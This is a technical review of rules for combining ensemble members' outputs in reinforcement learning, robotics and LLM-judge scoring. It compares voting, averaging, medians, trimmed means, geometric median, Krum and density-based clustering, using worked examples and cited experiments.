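The results suggest that averaging did worse than voting in the mixed ensembles mainly because the two designs' value estimates had different ranges. With 20 members, and totalled over the three amounts of data, voting succeeded 119 times out of 150 with small networks, 120 times with deep ones and 130 times with ten of each. Averaging succeeded 119, 109 and 113 times. Mixing the designs helped voting, but averaging did no better than with small networks alone. We would expect this if the design with the wider range largely decided the average and the other had little effect.

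Voting also did better with deep networks alone, which different ranges between designs cannot explain. One very bad Q-function could explain it, but so could different ranges among networks of the same design. In each training round, the program scaled the target values to between −1 and 1 and scaled the network's outputs back afterwards, so each network's range depended on its own training history. Q-learning also tends to overestimate values because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates, and networks that overestimate by different amounts would develop different ranges. Some later methods counter this overestimation by training on the minimum of several members' estimates.

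Voting's advantage among deep networks is also less firm. It came entirely from the largest data sets, where voting succeeded 175 times out of 200 and averaging 159. On the smaller ones averaging was slightly ahead, 258 to 254 out of 400. Hans and Udluft did not try averaging the Q-values after giving every network the same typical spread, which would test the cause directly. If the gap then closed, the networks' different ranges would be the cause, and if it remained, the cause would be very bad values in particular states.

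### Later tests of eight rules

Van Hasselt tested ensembles of seven learning algorithms on two small grids, two versions of a larger maze, and a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. He gave all the members the same exploration setting and tuned it only coarsely, so some of them did badly. The table gives results after training for the best single algorithm, the average single algorithm and four of the eight rules. The first four columns show reward per step, and the last shows the number of steps to reach the top of the hill, where fewer is better.

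| Rule | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Maze | Noisy maze | Hill (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single algorithm | 6.03 | 11.61 | 7.03 | 5.33 | 136 |
| Average single algorithm | 3.32 | 7.17 | 5.80 | 5.18 | 207 |
| Plurality (majority) vote | 6.19 | 10.78 | 7.03 | 5.29 | 172 |
| Rank vote | 3.57 | 9.49 | 7.05 | 5.29 | 162 |
| Sum of probabilities | 3.67 | 11.59 | 6.96 | 5.32 | 144 |
| Product of probabilities | 3.89 | 5.95 | 6.38 | 5.31 | 130 |

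In the second grid, ACLA, one of the seven members, averaged −8.54 on its own, but the vote that included it scored 10.78. Including ACLA did little harm to the performance of most combining rules.

The product was the exception. It was the best rule on the hill but the worst in the second grid and the ordinary maze. In the table, the members chose with some randomness. When van Hasselt made each member always take its highest-rated action, the product fell far behind the other seven rules in four of the five tasks, scoring −1.50 in the second grid against at least 9.43 for the others. Each member then gives probability 0 to every action except its highest-rated one, so unless all seven agree, every product is 0 and the rule cannot rank the actions.

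These results seem to contradict the earlier study, in which multiplication did well. Van Hasselt suspects that his coarse tuning explains the discrepancy. In the 2008 work, he and Wiering first tuned each algorithm separately. Dividing a member's values by a suitable temperature also rescales them, so tuning may have corrected the differences in scale that make a product or an average unreliable.

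The plurality vote's large lead in the first grid came mostly from randomness in how members voted, rather than from combining their opinions. Rewards there were randomly −100 or +100, so a few lucky rewards could make walking into a wall look like a good action, and an ensemble could get stuck repeating it. Each member drew its vote at random according to its probabilities, which got the agent moving again. When the members always voted for their favourites, the score fell from 6.19 to 3.25. Van Hasselt still recommends plurality voting as a practical default because it is simple and consistently found good policies. He expects it to do worse when there are many more actions than members, because the votes would scatter.

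### Voting at every step

Choosing the majority action at each step does not guarantee a sensible sequence of actions. If two members steer left around the tree, two steer right and the fifth switches between the two from one camera image to the next, the car weaves towards the trunk. This often corrects itself because a policy depends on the current state. Once the car is clearly on the left, the members that steered right usually steer left as well.

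But a vote can also fail permanently without noise or a bad member. Suppose a car enters a roundabout with three exits, all leading to its destination, and each of three members plans to take a different one. At the first exit, two of the three vote to stay on the roundabout. The same happens at the second and third exits, so the car circles forever, although any member alone would have left within one lap.

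Averaging Q-values can escape this trap because it takes into account how strongly each member prefers its exit. Suppose each member values its own exit at 10 and the other two at 9, and these values are multiplied by 0.95 for each further exit the car has to wait for. At any exit, the member that prefers it values staying on at 8.57, since the car would need a full lap to return. The other two value staying on at 9.50 and 9.03. Leaving then averages 9.33 and staying on 9.03, so the car leaves. If the members valued the other exits at 8, leaving would average 8.67, less than staying on, and the car would keep circling.

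The problem arises because each member's Q-value assumes that the same member will choose every later action. The 9.50 that one member gives to staying on assumes that the agent will take the next exit, but the other members will outvote that member there.

Hans and Udluft mention, but did not test, the alternative of always following the member that most often agrees with the majority. This suits tasks with two equally good solutions, where mixing them might be worse than either. The agent then carries out one coherent plan, but the other members no longer cancel the chosen member's errors. A hostile member could get selected by agreeing with the majority in every ordinary situation, then have full control in the one situation that matters. Van Hasselt suggests a milder version for future work, in which members that agree with the others more often get more weight in the vote.

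Following one member at a time has a clearer advantage during learning. Chourasia and Singla trained ensembles of ten on four grid puzzles, such as finding the right key to a locked room. The only reward comes at the end, so an agent has to complete a long plan to find out whether it works. Following one randomly chosen member for a whole episode scored 0.38, 0.47, 0.90 and 0.52 on the four puzzles. Majority voting at every step scored 0.37, 0.13, 0.53 and 0.20, and averaging Q-values never scored above 0.10.

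### Voting among weakened members

Switching between plans seems to matter less after training, at least in video games. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten Q-networks on 55 Atari games. During training, one randomly chosen member played each episode, and all ten learned from the shared recordings. After training, they compared taking a majority vote at every step with following one random member for a whole episode. The vote scored significantly higher in almost all games. If switching between plans had often ruined play, the single member should have scored higher in more games.

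In most games, a single ensemble member acting alone scored lower than an ordinary agent trained by itself on the same amount of data. Each member had generated only a tenth of the data it learned from, and the other members had generated the rest. To test whether this caused the lower scores, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical batches of data, with one agent playing 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The agent that played less did much worse than its partner, by about as much as the ensemble members had fallen short of the ordinary agent.

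Voting made up for this loss in many games but not all, so an ensemble can beat each of its members and still be no better than one agent trained alone. Using fewer members or letting them share parts of their networks improved the individual members but also made them more alike, so voting helped less. Lin and colleagues had more success when they also trained each network to predict the other members' Q-values. This improved the members while keeping them different, and the vote among them scored highest overall.

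### Choosing an agent for each situation

Another way to limit switching is to choose one member to suit the situation and put it in charge for a short period. *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (Song, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this in three stages.

1. The model reads a description of the game and divides the possible states into a few situations, such as exploring or fighting.
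2. Each agent plays, and the program records its average reward in each situation.
3. During the real game, the model looks at the screen every 30 steps and names the situation, and the agent with the best record in that situation takes over.

They tested the method on 13 Atari games with agents that differed only in their random starting points. The method had the highest average score, or tied for it, in 11 games. Majority voting scored below the best single agent in 8 of the 13. This doesn't contradict the results of Lin and colleagues, who compared the vote with a randomly chosen member, because a vote can beat the average member and still lose to the best one.

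The evidence for choosing by situation is still limited. The averages come from five random seeds, and scores vary widely. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the method averaged 1,116 (standard deviation 640), against 874 (standard deviation 123) for the best single agent. In *Up'n Down*, it averaged 1,852, below the best single agent's 1,928. The agents were also weak, having trained for at most 500,000 steps, compared with 200 million game frames in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

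The record for each situation counts only the rewards an agent earns there, so an agent that collects points quickly but leaves itself in a hopeless position can look like the best choice. A consistently bad agent rarely gets control, since its record is poor in every situation. But if an agent gets a good record by luck, or the language model misreads the screen, the wrong agent plays for 30 steps and the others cannot outvote it.

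## Real-valued outputs: medians, trimmed means and distance-based rules

Members that output steering angles have no identical answers to count, but each can still vote to move a proposed angle up or down, towards its own output. Suppose five members output −1.0, −0.4, 0.3, 0.9 and 8, where the 8 comes from a faulty controller. At any angle below 0.3, at least three members vote for a higher one, and at any angle above 0.3, at least three vote for a lower one. The median, 0.3, is the only angle at which neither side has a majority, which makes it the closest equivalent of a majority vote for real-valued outputs. The faulty controller has one vote for "higher" whether its output is 8 or 80, so the median is 0.3 in both cases.

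*DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well language models give legal consultations, takes the median of three judge models' scores for this reason and calls it "the continuous-score analogue of majority voting". If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score that none of them gave. The test produced 168,383 scores with three judges. In the two categories that depend most on professional judgement, using the mean instead would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

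One member's output is the median of five if it lies between the two middle outputs of the other four. Otherwise, the median is whichever of those two is nearer to it. The faulty controller can therefore set the median to any value from −0.4 to 0.3, but not outside that range.

### What the median costs

Suppose the members' noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. The two middle outputs of the four healthy members are then about 0.6s apart on average. If a fifth member outputs an enormous angle to the right, the median becomes the rightmost of these two outputs, which is on average 0.30s to the right of the correct value. The same member can shift the mean without limit.

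When none of the five members is biased, the median has a variance of about 0.29s², against 0.20s² for the mean, because it uses the order of the outputs but little of the information in the distances between them. The table gives the typical error of both rules when s is 1 degree and one member is biased.

| Bias of one member (degrees) | Mean of 5 | Median of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
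| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 16.01 | 0.67 |

The median is better than the mean when the bias exceeds about 2.4s. Its typical error never exceeds 0.67s, so unlike the mean it is always more accurate than a single clean member. An engineer who doesn't know the bias can compare the two possible mistakes. Choosing the median when no member is biased adds 0.09 degrees to the typical error, while choosing the mean when one member has a bias of 8 degrees adds 1 degree.

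One bad member matters less in a larger ensemble. Among 25 members, it can shift the median by only about 0.05s on average. But if a fifth of the members are biased in the same direction, the shift stays near 0.3s regardless of the ensemble's size.

### Trimming the extremes

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It sorts the outputs, drops the f lowest and the f highest, and averages the rest:

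$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f}x_{(i)}$$

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the n outputs. With f = 0 the formula gives the mean, and with an odd n and the largest possible f it gives the median. For the five controllers and f = 1, it drops −1.0 and 8 and averages the other three, giving 0.27.

With five healthy members, the trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest outputs has a variance of about 0.23s², between those of the mean and the median. If one member is arbitrarily far off, the trimmed mean's typical error is about 0.63s, slightly below the median's 0.67s. The trimmed mean is therefore better than the median when at most one member is bad. If two controllers output 80, however, one 80 stays in the average, which comes to 26.6 degrees, while the median is still 0.3.

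The user has to choose f in advance. If the rule trims fewer outputs than are bad, the error is again unlimited, and if it trims more, it discards good outputs and becomes noisier (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026, *RoPoLL*).

Xie and colleagues proposed a variant that averages the n − f outputs nearest to the median, so it drops f outputs in total instead of f from each end. For the controllers, it drops only the 8 and returns −0.05, the mean of the four healthy outputs. It also needs a value for f.

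### Medians of vectors

An output with several numbers, such as a steering angle and a brake pressure, has no natural order from low to high. The simplest solution is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the ordinary median of each number separately. If xᵢⱼ is the j-th number in member i's output, the j-th number of the result is

$$\mu_j=\operatorname{median}(x_{1j},x_{2j},\ldots,x_{nj})$$

The coordinate-wise median may not be a weighted average of the members' outputs, even when no member is faulty. Suppose three controllers steer a spacecraft with three thrusters, and each proposes firing a different thruster at full power. Their outputs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In each position, two members have 0 and one has 1, so the median is (0, 0, 0) and no thruster fires. The numbers in any weighted average of these outputs add up to 1, but those in the median add up to 0.

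Treating each number separately helps when the faults are scattered. Suppose a bad connection corrupts the first number from one member, the second from another, and so on, until every vector contains an error. Any rule that returns one member's whole vector must then return a vector that contains an error. Xie and colleagues proved that the coordinate-wise median still works if fewer than half of the values in each position are wrong.

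The geometric median treats each output as a single point. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the outputs:

$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z-x_i\rVert$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and for single numbers the formula gives the ordinary median. For the spacecraft it gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a third of full power on every thruster. We can picture each output pulling z towards itself. Under the mean, which minimises squared distances, the pull grows with distance, so one remote output can drag the result anywhere. Under the geometric median every output pulls equally hard, so remote outputs can drag the result arbitrarily far only if they make up at least half of the ensemble.

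The geometric median has no simple formula, but a short procedure from 1937, the Weiszfeld iteration, finds it.

1. Start at the mean of the outputs.
2. Give each output a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current point.
3. Move to the weighted average, and repeat from step 2 until the point stops moving.

Step 2 divides by zero if the point lands on an output, so programs set a small minimum distance. According to Acharya and colleagues, the computation takes microseconds for a panel of up to 20 members with five scores each. For vectors with billions of parameters, the repeated passes over the data require substantial computation.

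### Krum: choosing one member's output

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in place of fixed weighted averages, returns the output that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. For f bad members, each output gets the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

where Nᵢ is the set of the n − f − 2 other outputs nearest to output i. The output with the lowest score wins. For the five controllers and f = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. Both −0.4 and 0.3 score 0.85, while 8 scores about 110. Krum breaks the tie in favour of the member with the lower number, here −0.4.

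Adding up the squared distances to all the other outputs, instead of only the nearest ones, would be unsafe because two bad members can cooperate. Suppose five healthy controllers output −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to 0, while one bad member outputs 600 and another outputs 100. The mean of the seven is 100, and the mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the outputs, so the rule would pick 100. With f = 2, Krum compares each output with only its three nearest neighbours. The 600 no longer affects the healthy outputs' scores, so Krum picks 0.2, which ties with 0.3 for the lowest score.

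Krum's proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so it allows at most one bad member among five and eleven among 25. The rule compares every pair of outputs, so its computation grows with the square of the number of members.

Krum returns a single member's output, so it never produces a compromise that no member chose, such as firing no thruster. It is a simple case of choosing where the members cluster, which suits actions that cannot safely be averaged. But it cancels little noise. When Xie and colleagues trained a network with 20 healthy workers, Krum was one of the two slowest rules they tested, while the geometric median and Multi-Krum, which averages several of Krum's picks, did as well as plain averaging.

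### A guarantee relative to the spread

Because the breakdown point reflects only unlimited damage, researchers now prefer a guarantee that limits the damage itself. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare a rule's result F with the mean of the good members. A rule is robust to f bad members if, for every possible set S of n − f good members,

$$\lVert F-\bar x_S\rVert^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2$$

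Here x̄_S is the mean of the good members. The sum on the right, divided by n − f, is their variance, or spread. The constant κ depends on the rule and on f and n, but not on the bad members' outputs. If the good members agree exactly, the spread is 0 and the rule must return their answer. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) used a similar guarantee in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* and note that such a rule then works like a majority vote.

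The table gives the constants that Allouah and colleagues proved, where r = f/(n − 2f) and d is the number of values in each output.

| Rule | Bad members tolerated among 25 | Work grows as | κ | κ, 5 of 25 bad | κ, 1 of 25 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 12, if f is set to 12 | dn log n | 6r(1 + r) | 2.67 | 0.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 | dn | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 4.36 |
| Geometric median | 12 | dn per round | 4(1 + r)² | 7.11 | 4.36 |
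| Krum | 11 | dn² | 6(1 + r) | 8 | 6.26 |
| Best possible | 12 | – | r | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Krum's constant is for a version that counts one more neighbour than the original. The guarantee for this version holds with up to 12 bad members. One bad member in five gives the same constants as five in 25. The four healthy controllers have a spread of 0.51, so Krum's squared error is at most 8 × 0.51 = 4.1, and its result lies within about 2 degrees of their mean. The actual distance is 0.35 degrees. The constants cover the worst case, so typical errors can be much smaller.

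The proof for the geometric median is short and shows why a bad output can be any size. Let c be the mean of the good members and D the distance from c to the geometric median. Each good member's distance to the geometric median is at least D minus its distance to c. Each bad member's distance to the geometric median is at least its distance to c minus D. Adding these up over n − f good and f bad members gives a total of at least (n − 2f)D, plus the bad members' distances to c, minus the good members' distances to c. But the geometric median has the smallest total distance of any point, so this total cannot exceed the total distance to c, which also contains the bad members' distances. They cancel, leaving

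$$(n-2f)\,D\;\le\;2\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-c\rVert$$

Squaring this and comparing it with the spread gives the constant in the table.

As bad members become rarer, the trimmed mean's constant shrinks towards 0, but the constants for the medians and Krum don't. Suppose 24 healthy members split evenly, twelve at −1 and twelve at +1, and a single bad member outputs +1. The healthy mean is 0, but the bad member breaks the tie and makes the median +1. Krum also returns +1, while the trimmed mean with f = 1 is about 0.04.

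No rule can bring the constant below r. Suppose 20 members output 0 and five output 1. If the five that output 1 are bad, the good members all output 0, so the rule has to return 0. But the bad members could instead be five of those that output 0. The good members' mean is then 0.25. The rule receives the same 25 numbers, so it still returns 0, an error of 0.25.

### Bias hidden within the spread

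A biased member's output can lie close to the others. If its bias is only 1s, it shifts the mean of five outputs by 0.20s and the median by about 0.18s on average, so the median removes little of the bias. At a bias of 2s, the shifts are 0.40s and 0.27s. The median protects strongly only when the biased output lies far from the others.

A faulty member does more harm when the healthy members disagree more. Suppose fog makes the four healthy controllers output −10, −4, 3 and 9 on a straight road, and the faulty one outputs 9. The faulty output is no more extreme than a healthy one, so a rule that uses only the five numbers has no basis for removing it. The plain mean is 1.4, and the robust rules all do worse. The trimmed mean is 2.7, the median is 3, and Krum returns 9 because the faulty output and the healthy 9 are each other's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0.

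Malicious participants in distributed training can exploit the same weakness. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that many defences fail when honest updates vary more than the defences' proofs allow.

One remedy is to make the good members more alike before combining them. In distributed training, Farhadkhani and colleagues have each worker send a running average of its recent updates. The random differences between honest workers shrink over time, which makes a bad worker's updates harder to disguise. Averaging does not remove lasting differences, such as those between hospitals with different patients.

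To handle lasting differences between members, Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces every output with the average of its n − f nearest outputs, including itself, and then applies a rule such as the median. For the controllers on a clear day, the four healthy outputs all become −0.05 and the 8 becomes 2.2, so the median is exactly the healthy mean. In the fog, three of the mixed outputs are 4.25, and the median gets worse, rising from 3 to 4.25. Similarly, mixing lowers the constant in Krum's proven error bound from about 6.1 to 0.6 when one member in 100 is bad, but raises it from 8 to 18 when one in five is. The method therefore suits large groups with few bad members and does not improve the guarantee for a five-member ensemble.

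### Tests on forecasts and evaluator scores

Without a bad member, the choice of rule may hardly matter. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to forecast events. When ten forecasts per question were combined, the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) was 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median. Larger outliers can make the choice matter even if nobody plants them. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median of thirty forecasts generally beat their mean in data from forecasting tournaments.

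Acharya and colleagues had 13 openly available language models score answers, formed panels of three models, and added errors at known rates. One data set had 1,000 answers, with human ratings from 0 to 4 on five qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. In one test, the researchers replaced 30% of the models' outputs with random combinations of 0s and 4s. For a panel of three smaller models, the typical error was about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median on this kind of error. With no added errors, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's across all panels and data sets. When the researchers replaced scores with the human ratings plus unbiased noise, the mean was slightly better, as theory predicts.

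Their most dramatic result is less informative. When 40% of the outputs were replaced by scores that could lie thousands of points outside the 0-to-4 scale, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was 9.2, so even the median's estimate was useless. At that rate, two or more of the three judges are corrupted in 35% of cases, which no rule of this kind can correct. Limiting every score to the scale would also keep the mean's error on each quality to at most 4.

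In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026), Tian, Ding and colleagues had five small models score 2,000 answers written by language models. They compared the scores with a measure of quality based on how many words each answer shared with a reference answer. Four evaluators' scores correlated positively with quality, but the fifth's had a correlation of −0.49, although the researchers had not deliberately included a bad evaluator. The mean of the five scores had a correlation of 0.58 with quality, the trimmed mean 0.73 and the median 0.75. The median matched the best single evaluator without anyone needing to know in advance which evaluator was best.

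Tian and colleagues then simulated a network that pays for answers according to the combined score of three evaluators drawn from the five. When four of the five maliciously lowered their scores, the average payment fell by 52% with the mean and 57% with the median. Any three evaluators included at least two malicious ones, so the median was always a malicious evaluator's score, while the mean still gave the honest evaluator some weight when it was drawn. The trimmed mean gave the same result as the median because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one.

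## Continuous actions: choosing where the members cluster

A median works well when the members' outputs scatter around one correct value, but an action can have several good values. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road and the car can pass it on either side. Suppose also that steering commands run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and any command between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. The five members output −0.80, −0.75, −0.70, 0.70 and 0.75. Each of these commands avoids the obstacle, but their mean, −0.16, hits it.

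The members output numbers, and each number occurs only once, so every command has one vote, although a vote between "left" and "right" would choose left, three to two. Duell and Udluft (2013), in *Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, faced the problem of combining such outputs with gas turbine controllers, which adjust several settings by continuous amounts. They tried the mean, the median and three rules based on where the members' actions lie close together.

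### Five rules on the same commands

The mean is −0.16 and the median is −0.70, which is safe. But this result depends on the number of members being odd. If the member that output −0.70 fails, the two middle commands are −0.75 and 0.70, and the usual median is their midpoint, −0.025. For actions made up of several numbers, Duell and Udluft used the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each number separately and so can combine one member's steering with another's braking.

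Binning divides the range into intervals of equal size, called bins, and counts the actions in each. It then returns either the centre of the fullest bin or the mean of the actions in it. With five bins between −1 and 1, the three left commands all fall in the bin from −1 to −0.6. Its centre is −0.80, and the mean of the commands in it is −0.75.

The density rule needs no bins. It gives each action a score for how many other actions lie near it:

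$$d_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}(a_{il}-a_{jl})^2}{r^2}\right)$$

N is the number of members, k is the number of values in an action, and aᵢₗ is the l-th value in member i's action. The width r sets what counts as near. An identical action adds 1 to the score, an action at distance r adds 0.37, and one at distance 2r adds 0.02. Every action also adds 1 to its own score. The action with the highest score wins, so this is a vote in which similar actions give one another partial votes.

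The last rule repeatedly drops the action farthest from the mean.

1. The mean of all five commands is −0.16. The farthest command is 0.75, so the rule drops it.
2. The mean of the other four is −0.39. The farthest command is now 0.70, and the rule drops that too.
3. The mean of the remaining three is −0.75. The commands −0.80 and −0.70 are equally far from it, so the rule drops either one.
4. Two commands remain. The rule returns their average, which is −0.725 or −0.775, or picks one of them at random.

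This rule has no width or number of bins to set, but it does not always find the tightest group. Suppose the commands are −0.80, −0.75, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. The mean is 0.01, and the rule first drops −0.80 and then −0.75, the only two commands that nearly agree. It ends with 0.30 and 0.50, whose average of 0.40 hits the obstacle.

### How widths and bin edges change the winner

Duell and Udluft scaled every dimension to run from −1 to 1 and give r as 0.001. At that width, two commands 0.05 apart add e⁻²⁵⁰⁰ to each other's score, which a computer rounds to 0. All five steering commands then score exactly 1, so the rule needs a tie-break. Even commands 0.003 apart would add only about 0.0001 to each other's score.

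The printed value may be a mistake. If 0.001 were the value of r², neighbours 0.05 apart would add 0.08 to each other's score, and −0.75 would win. Alternatively, many of the members' actions may have been almost identical, for example because several controllers pushed with maximum force. The table shows the scores for the printed width and two larger ones.

| Command | r = 0.001 | r = 0.1 | r = 2 |
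|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | 1 | 2.15 | 4.12 |
| −0.75 | 1 | 2.56 | 4.16 |
| −0.70 | 1 | 2.15 | 4.20 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.78 | 3.77 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

With r = 0.1 the rule returns −0.75, the middle of the larger group. With r = 2 every member counts almost equally, and the rule returns the command nearest to the mean. That command is safe here, but if a member had output −0.1, the rule would favour it with the same wide window.

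The width r can also decide whether the car goes left or right. Suppose the left commands are more spread out, at −0.90, −0.75 and −0.60, while the right ones are still 0.70 and 0.75. With r = 0.1, the best left command scores 1.21 and the right ones 1.78, so the car goes right even though three of the five members chose left. With r = 0.2, the best left command scores 2.14 and the right ones 1.94, so the car goes left.

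Bins have the same problem at their edges. With 20 bins of width 0.1, where a command on an edge belongs to the bin on its right, −0.80 and −0.75 share a bin and −0.70 falls into the next. The two right commands also share a bin, so left and right tie. If −0.80 and −0.70 shift by 0.01, to −0.81 and −0.69, the three left commands fall into different bins, and right wins with two votes. The number of bins also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With only five bins per number, a robot arm whose action consists of seven numbers has 5⁷ = 78,125 bins, and an edge in any of the seven dimensions can split a group of similar actions.

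### One member can still decide

Suppose the other four members output −0.80, −0.75, 0.70 and 0.75. The fifth can then place the median anywhere from −0.75 to 0.70. If it outputs 0, the median is 0, and the car drives straight into the obstacle. The median's breakdown point of 3/5 does not prevent this, because the harmful value lies between the outputs of healthy members.

With the density rule at r = 0.1, the fifth member can only affect which side the car steers to. If it outputs 0.72, the car steers right at 0.72. If it outputs 0, it scores 1 and each of the others scores 1.78, so the rule picks one of the four safe commands. Dropping the farthest action also returns a safe command in this case, 0.725. With the mean, the car crashes whatever the fifth member outputs, because the result always lies between −0.22 and 0.18.

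When both sides are equally good, four members split evenly 37.5% of the time, as in any vote on a balanced question. Letting one member break the tie is harmless if both sides are safe, but dangerous if the sides differ, for example because a cyclist is on the right and two members have missed it. The car could also brake on a near-tie instead of choosing a side.

Two bad members can do more harm than one if the window is narrow. Suppose 23 of 25 members steer left with commands 0.01 apart, and two hostile members both output exactly 0. With r = 0.001, the good commands score 1 each and the hostile ones 2, so the vote picks 0 and the car hits the obstacle. Krum avoids this because it compares each output with most of the others, so a close pair is not enough to be chosen.

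### The gas turbine and the swinging pole

Duell and Udluft wanted ensembles because testing a bad controller on a real turbine can damage the turbine or reduce its power output. Their learning algorithm produced a new policy after every pass through the recorded data. Some of these policies were poor no matter how long training continued, as with Hans and Udluft's pole-balancing networks.

They tested the rules on two simulations. In one, a controller had to swing a hanging pole upright by applying a force between −15 and 15 newtons. The training data were 5,000 observations of random forces. The other simulated a gas turbine with two settings, which the controller could raise or lower at each step. One setting reduces combustion humming but increases emissions. The other also reduces humming but heats the turbine, and too much accumulated heat brings a penalty later.

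For each task, the researchers ran training 25 times, with 2,500 passes per run. They then built 500 ensembles, one for each pass count from 2,000 to 2,499, by combining the 25 policies the runs had produced at that point. On the turbine, all the ensembles performed reliably, while many single policies did badly. On the pole task, every ensemble swung the pole up, though some did so late or did not hold it steady.

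The five rules gave comparable results on both tasks, so the experiment is good evidence for combining policies but gives no reason to prefer the density rule, whose results the paper plots, to a plain mean. Since the mean did as well as the rest, the members probably seldom split between distant good actions, or the splits resolved within a few steps. The 500 ensembles also come from the same 25 training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 500 independent tests.

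*SEERL* (Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues, 2021) used the same rules, with five bins and an even narrower window of 0.0001. It built each ensemble from a single training run by raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of the training steps) in cycles, saving a policy at the end of each cycle, and selecting five that were both accurate and different from one another. The ensemble beat four standard algorithms on five of six simulated walking and swimming robots. With a two-legged "cheetah" that had to run, it scored 11,658, against 7,269 for the best of the four.

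These results do not distinguish between the rules either. The same study found that too much diversity hurts performance. On the video game *Breakout*, where the actions are discrete, an ensemble of independently trained policies did worse than an ensemble of policies from a single training run. Saphal and colleagues suggest that the independent policies overlapped too little for a vote to find a good action. A search for clusters among continuous actions would face the same difficulty.

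### Robot arms with more than one good movement

Robots that learn from human demonstrations often see the same task done in different ways. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a cup that a robot can grasp by its handle or its rim, where the average of the two may not be a grasp at all. Researchers call each such group of good actions a mode. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) observed the problem within a single policy. A policy trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the demonstrations, and in a navigation task such a policy sometimes collided with an obstacle that the demonstrators had passed on different sides.

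Diffusion policies are meant to avoid this. They refine random numbers step by step into a short sequence of movements, so different starting numbers can lead to different modes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that these policies often learn only one mode anyway. In their test, a robot had to turn a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, and pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well. They trained ten policies on perfectly balanced demonstrations. On average, each policy pushed in its preferred direction 97.6% of the time, and the preferred direction varied between policies.

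An ensemble of such policies would be in the same situation as the five steering controllers. Zhang and colleagues did not test such an ensemble, but if each of five policies independently chose between two directions with equal probability, all five would agree in only 2 of 32 cases. In the other 94%, the mean would mix the two directions.

There is also evidence that averaging is nearly harmless. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) drew 64 actions from one policy at every step and used their mean. Compared with using one randomly drawn action, this lowered success only from 97% to 95% at pushing the T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% in a kitchen task, and from 80% to 76% at hanging up a tool. Even where two directions were equally good, they found a single cluster of actions. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) likewise found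 few situations with several modes in the standard simulated tests.

The two sets of findings are consistent. If each trained policy has settled on one direction, its own samples agree and averaging them is safe. Separately trained policies may have settled on different directions, and Pan and colleagues' test does not cover that case. The error from averaging also depends on the situation. *E0* (2025) examined 10,000 moments from recorded robot demonstrations and grouped the actions taken in similar situations into two modes. Where the modes were most distinct, the mean action lay 46% farther from the nearest mode than where they were least distinct.

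### Density, clusters and composition in recent robot work

Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025), in *KDPE*, applied the density rule to 100 movement sequences sampled from one diffusion policy. They estimated the density of the last action the robot would carry out before planning again, with separate widths for the position, the rotation and the opening of the gripper. Across ten simulated settings, the sequence with the highest density succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 84.9% for a random one and 71.6% for the one with the lowest density. When they used the density of the whole sequence instead, the chosen sequence succeeded 84.2% of the time, no better than a random one. Rosasco and colleagues attributed this to the number of dimensions, because 100 samples are too few to show where long sequences cluster.

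The gains on a real robot were small. It sorted cubes successfully in 44 of 100 attempts instead of 41, a difference that chance could easily produce. Rosasco and colleagues also note that the density rule filters out rare actions, which are sometimes the ones that get a robot out of an unfamiliar situation.

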